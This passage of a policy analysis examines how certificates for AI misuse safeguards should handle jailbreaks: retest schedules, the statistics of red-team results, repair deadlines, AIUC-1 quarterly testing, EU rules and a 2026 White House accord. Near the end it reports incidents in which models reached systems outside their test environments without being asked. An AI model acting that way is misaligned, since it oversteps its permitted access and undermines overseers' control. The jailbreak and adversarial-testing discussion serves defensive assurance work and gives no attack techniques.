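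GovAI also recommends that developers report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. A certificate could set out the response to each kind of event in advance:

| Event | Assessor's response | Status in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer retrains a filter on reported jailbreaks | Rerun archived attacks and a sample of harmless requests | Valid |
| Developer replaces the model, loosens a filter or opens a new access route | Run a full round with at least 29 testers | New version not covered |
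| Someone releases a powerful new attack tool | Give it to five testers for a week | Under review |
| Someone reports a universal jailbreak | Try to reproduce it within two days | Under review, then suspended if it works and is public |
| Three months pass without a full round | Run one | Suspended if the round is late |

These numbers are examples. The assessor should set the actual ones before testing starts, because a developer will always have reasons to call a particular change minor.

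Suspending the certificate after any successful attack would be too strict for this claim. If 5% of skilled attackers could break the system, the claim would be true, but there would still be a 79% chance that at least one of 30 testers would succeed. One success among 30 testers puts the upper bound on the share of attackers who could break the system at about 15%, which neither supports nor refutes the claim.

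The assessor could then hire more testers, but could not simply keep testing until the result looks good. If the plan allows one extension, after exactly one tester succeeds, the extra round needs 28 testers, all of whom must fail. With fewer, a system that one in ten attackers could break would have more than a 5% chance of passing overall. Meanwhile, the developer has to block the jailbreak that the successful tester found, because the claim would become false if that jailbreak leaked.

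Before restoring a suspended certificate, the assessor should replay the original jailbreak and many variations of it, then check that the repair does not block too many harmless requests. New testers should also try to break the repaired system with full details of the old jailbreak. Those details give them an advantage over ordinary attackers, so their failure would be fairly convincing evidence that the repair works. Agreeing on these conditions in advance would prevent a repeat of June 2026, when neither Anthropic nor its customers knew which test Fable 5 had to pass to become available again.

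Suspending a certificate means the assessor no longer vouches for the claim. Whether customers can keep using the system is a separate decision, and the certificate should specify who makes it.

### When a repair takes longer than a month

Clymer and colleagues describe three policies that their hypothetical developer would follow:

1. Before launch, estimate the risk and release the system only if it is below the threshold.
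2. After launch, keep testing. The red team can spend months on one approach, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the dark web.
3. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, bring it down within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

They call the month arbitrary and use a simulation to check whether it is short enough. In the simulation, novices start harmful projects at random times, and a universal jailbreak then suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk takes time to rise because each project takes months. With the example settings, it crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, which seems to leave plenty of time for a one-month response.

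However, the three months start when the jailbreak appears, and the developer's month starts when it notices the problem. The policy works only if

time to notice + time to correct < time until the risk crosses the threshold

If the limit is 90 days and the developer has 30 days to correct a problem, it must notice the problem within 60 days. If criminals share a jailbreak privately for ten weeks before the developer notices it, the correction may not arrive until day 100, ten days past the limit. Finding jailbreaks early, through bounties and searches of criminal forums, therefore matters as much as repairing them quickly.

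The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt harm, or when. A widely publicised jailbreak might well lead more people to try. If the number of attempts doubled, the risk at each point would also double and would cross the threshold sooner.

If the repair isn't ready after a month, the developer's only option under the third policy is to restrict access. Although the simulation allows three months, the developer could reasonably ask for another month only if it knew when the jailbreak had started to circulate, and it usually won't. A certificate should therefore make the restriction automatic at the deadline, even if the developer expects to finish the repair a week later.

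The developer could restrict access by switching off the whole system, but a narrower measure may be enough. If a jailbreak gets the system to give dangerous answers about biology, the developer could block detailed biology questions from everyone except vetted scientists until the jailbreak is fixed. The assessor would have to test that restriction too, since a jailbreak that gets past the original filter may also get past the temporary one.

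The weakest part of this arrangement is the evidence that the developer would act in time. The safety case's only evidence for the one-month correction is the policy itself, which amounts to a promise. If millions of customers used the system, the commercial pressure to break that promise would be strong. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before launch. An assessor could go further by having someone report a working jailbreak anonymously, without warning most of the staff, and timing the repair. If ten out of ten repairs were on time, the upper bound on the share of late repairs would still be 26%, but that would be better evidence than a written policy.

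A month is also far too long for some harms. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably can't respond quickly enough if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such cases as an open question. Hacking is one example, since an attacker with a capable model may need only hours. A certificate that covers hacking should require the developer to restrict the affected abilities as soon as someone confirms a universal jailbreak, then look for a fix.

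Anthropic has done something similar to the first policy. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Holding back a new model is easier than withdrawing an old one, because no customers depend on it yet. The pause does not update the evidence about models that Anthropic has already released. For certification, the company would also have to define "improve" in advance, for instance as a number of hours that the filters must withstand expert testers. Without such a definition, an outsider could not tell whether better test results or commercial pressure had ended the pause.

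### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1 comes closest among existing schemes to continuous certification. It is a private standard that AIUC launched in 2025 for AI agents, such as customer-service bots that can issue refunds. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells such bots, a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months.

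The July 2026 release of the standard calls for adversarial testing at least quarterly, including jailbreak attempts and hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. The company that sells the agent should assign someone to fix each problem, with a deadline based on the problem's severity. Other requirements call for outside experts to test every three months for harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised actions.

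Attack results affect the certification decision, but there is no published pass mark. The requirement on adversarial testing sets no minimum number of hours and no maximum attack success rate. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC helps the customer close gaps and then runs the attacks, after which an auditor determines whether the agent conforms. Sensiba, another auditor, says customers fix the vulnerabilities found in testing before they receive a certificate. A successful attack therefore usually leads to a repair rather than a refusal. That is good for security, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether the testers broke the agent once or 50 times.

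The standard may not require testing for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. It requires companies to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. A company could apparently comply by describing its guardrails, without any evidence of how long they withstand an attack.

AIUC-1 also covers changes to the agent, but it doesn't always require outside tests of them. Companies must decide which changes, such as a new model or the removal of a guardrail, need formal approval, and must test those changes internally before deployment. One example in the standard is a change that raises or lowers performance on the company's tests by 10%. An outside tester might not see the new version for another three months. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is more demanding, since it would have a bank revisit its decision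 to use a system before using it beyond its approved limits.

Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. If an agent passes its audit in January and does badly in a July retest, a buyer who looks only at the certificate may not find out. AIUC could solve this by publishing the date and result of every retest. It already recommends status labels such as "conditionally approved", "restricted" and "suspended" to regulators, and these would be equally useful on its own certificates.

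Zeltser is also concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified unsafe agents. This gives AIUC a real incentive to test carefully for harms the insurance covers. The incentive is much weaker for a biological attack, because the damage could far exceed any policy and AIUC would collect premiums in every year without one.

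### European rules for general-purpose models

Unlike the high-risk systems that need certificates under the EU's AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", do not have to be certified by an outside body. Article 55 instead requires their providers to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. It sets no testing interval, minimum effort or pass mark, so under this article alone, no particular test result bars a model from the market.

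The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign must define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and release a model only if its risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must take measures such as holding back, restricting or withdrawing the model. A successful attack can therefore trigger these measures, but only if it raises the company's own risk estimate above the limit the company set.

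The code also requires signatories to update their report on a model when they have reason to think that its safety justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a change in the model's abilities. They must generally update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, though a company can skip this update if the model has not changed. That exception is too generous for jailbreaks if a company relies on it alone, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same.

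### The White House accord and its first deadlines

The American arrangement is newer and much less detailed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

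The AI accord is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, creates no government certification process and lacks detailed standards for what auditors must test. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so more detail may follow.

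On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates for five commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

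The auditors could start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The board committees could also meet before the auditors have found anything, since Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord calls for companies to correct the problems they identify, but it has no equivalent of the one-month deadline in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

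The accord doesn't clearly require attack testing, and no decision under it depends on the results. The auditor is supposed to assess whether controls work as intended, which would be hard to do well without attacking them. But a company could hire an auditor who mainly reads policies and interviews staff, and still claim to have kept its commitment.

The controls also cover more than jailbreaks. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies will monitor their models' alignment to ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Infosecurity Magazine connects similar language in the accord to recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached systems outside their test environments without being asked. An auditor could spend the whole first review on unexpected access and never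 test how long a malicious user would need to get help with a weapon.
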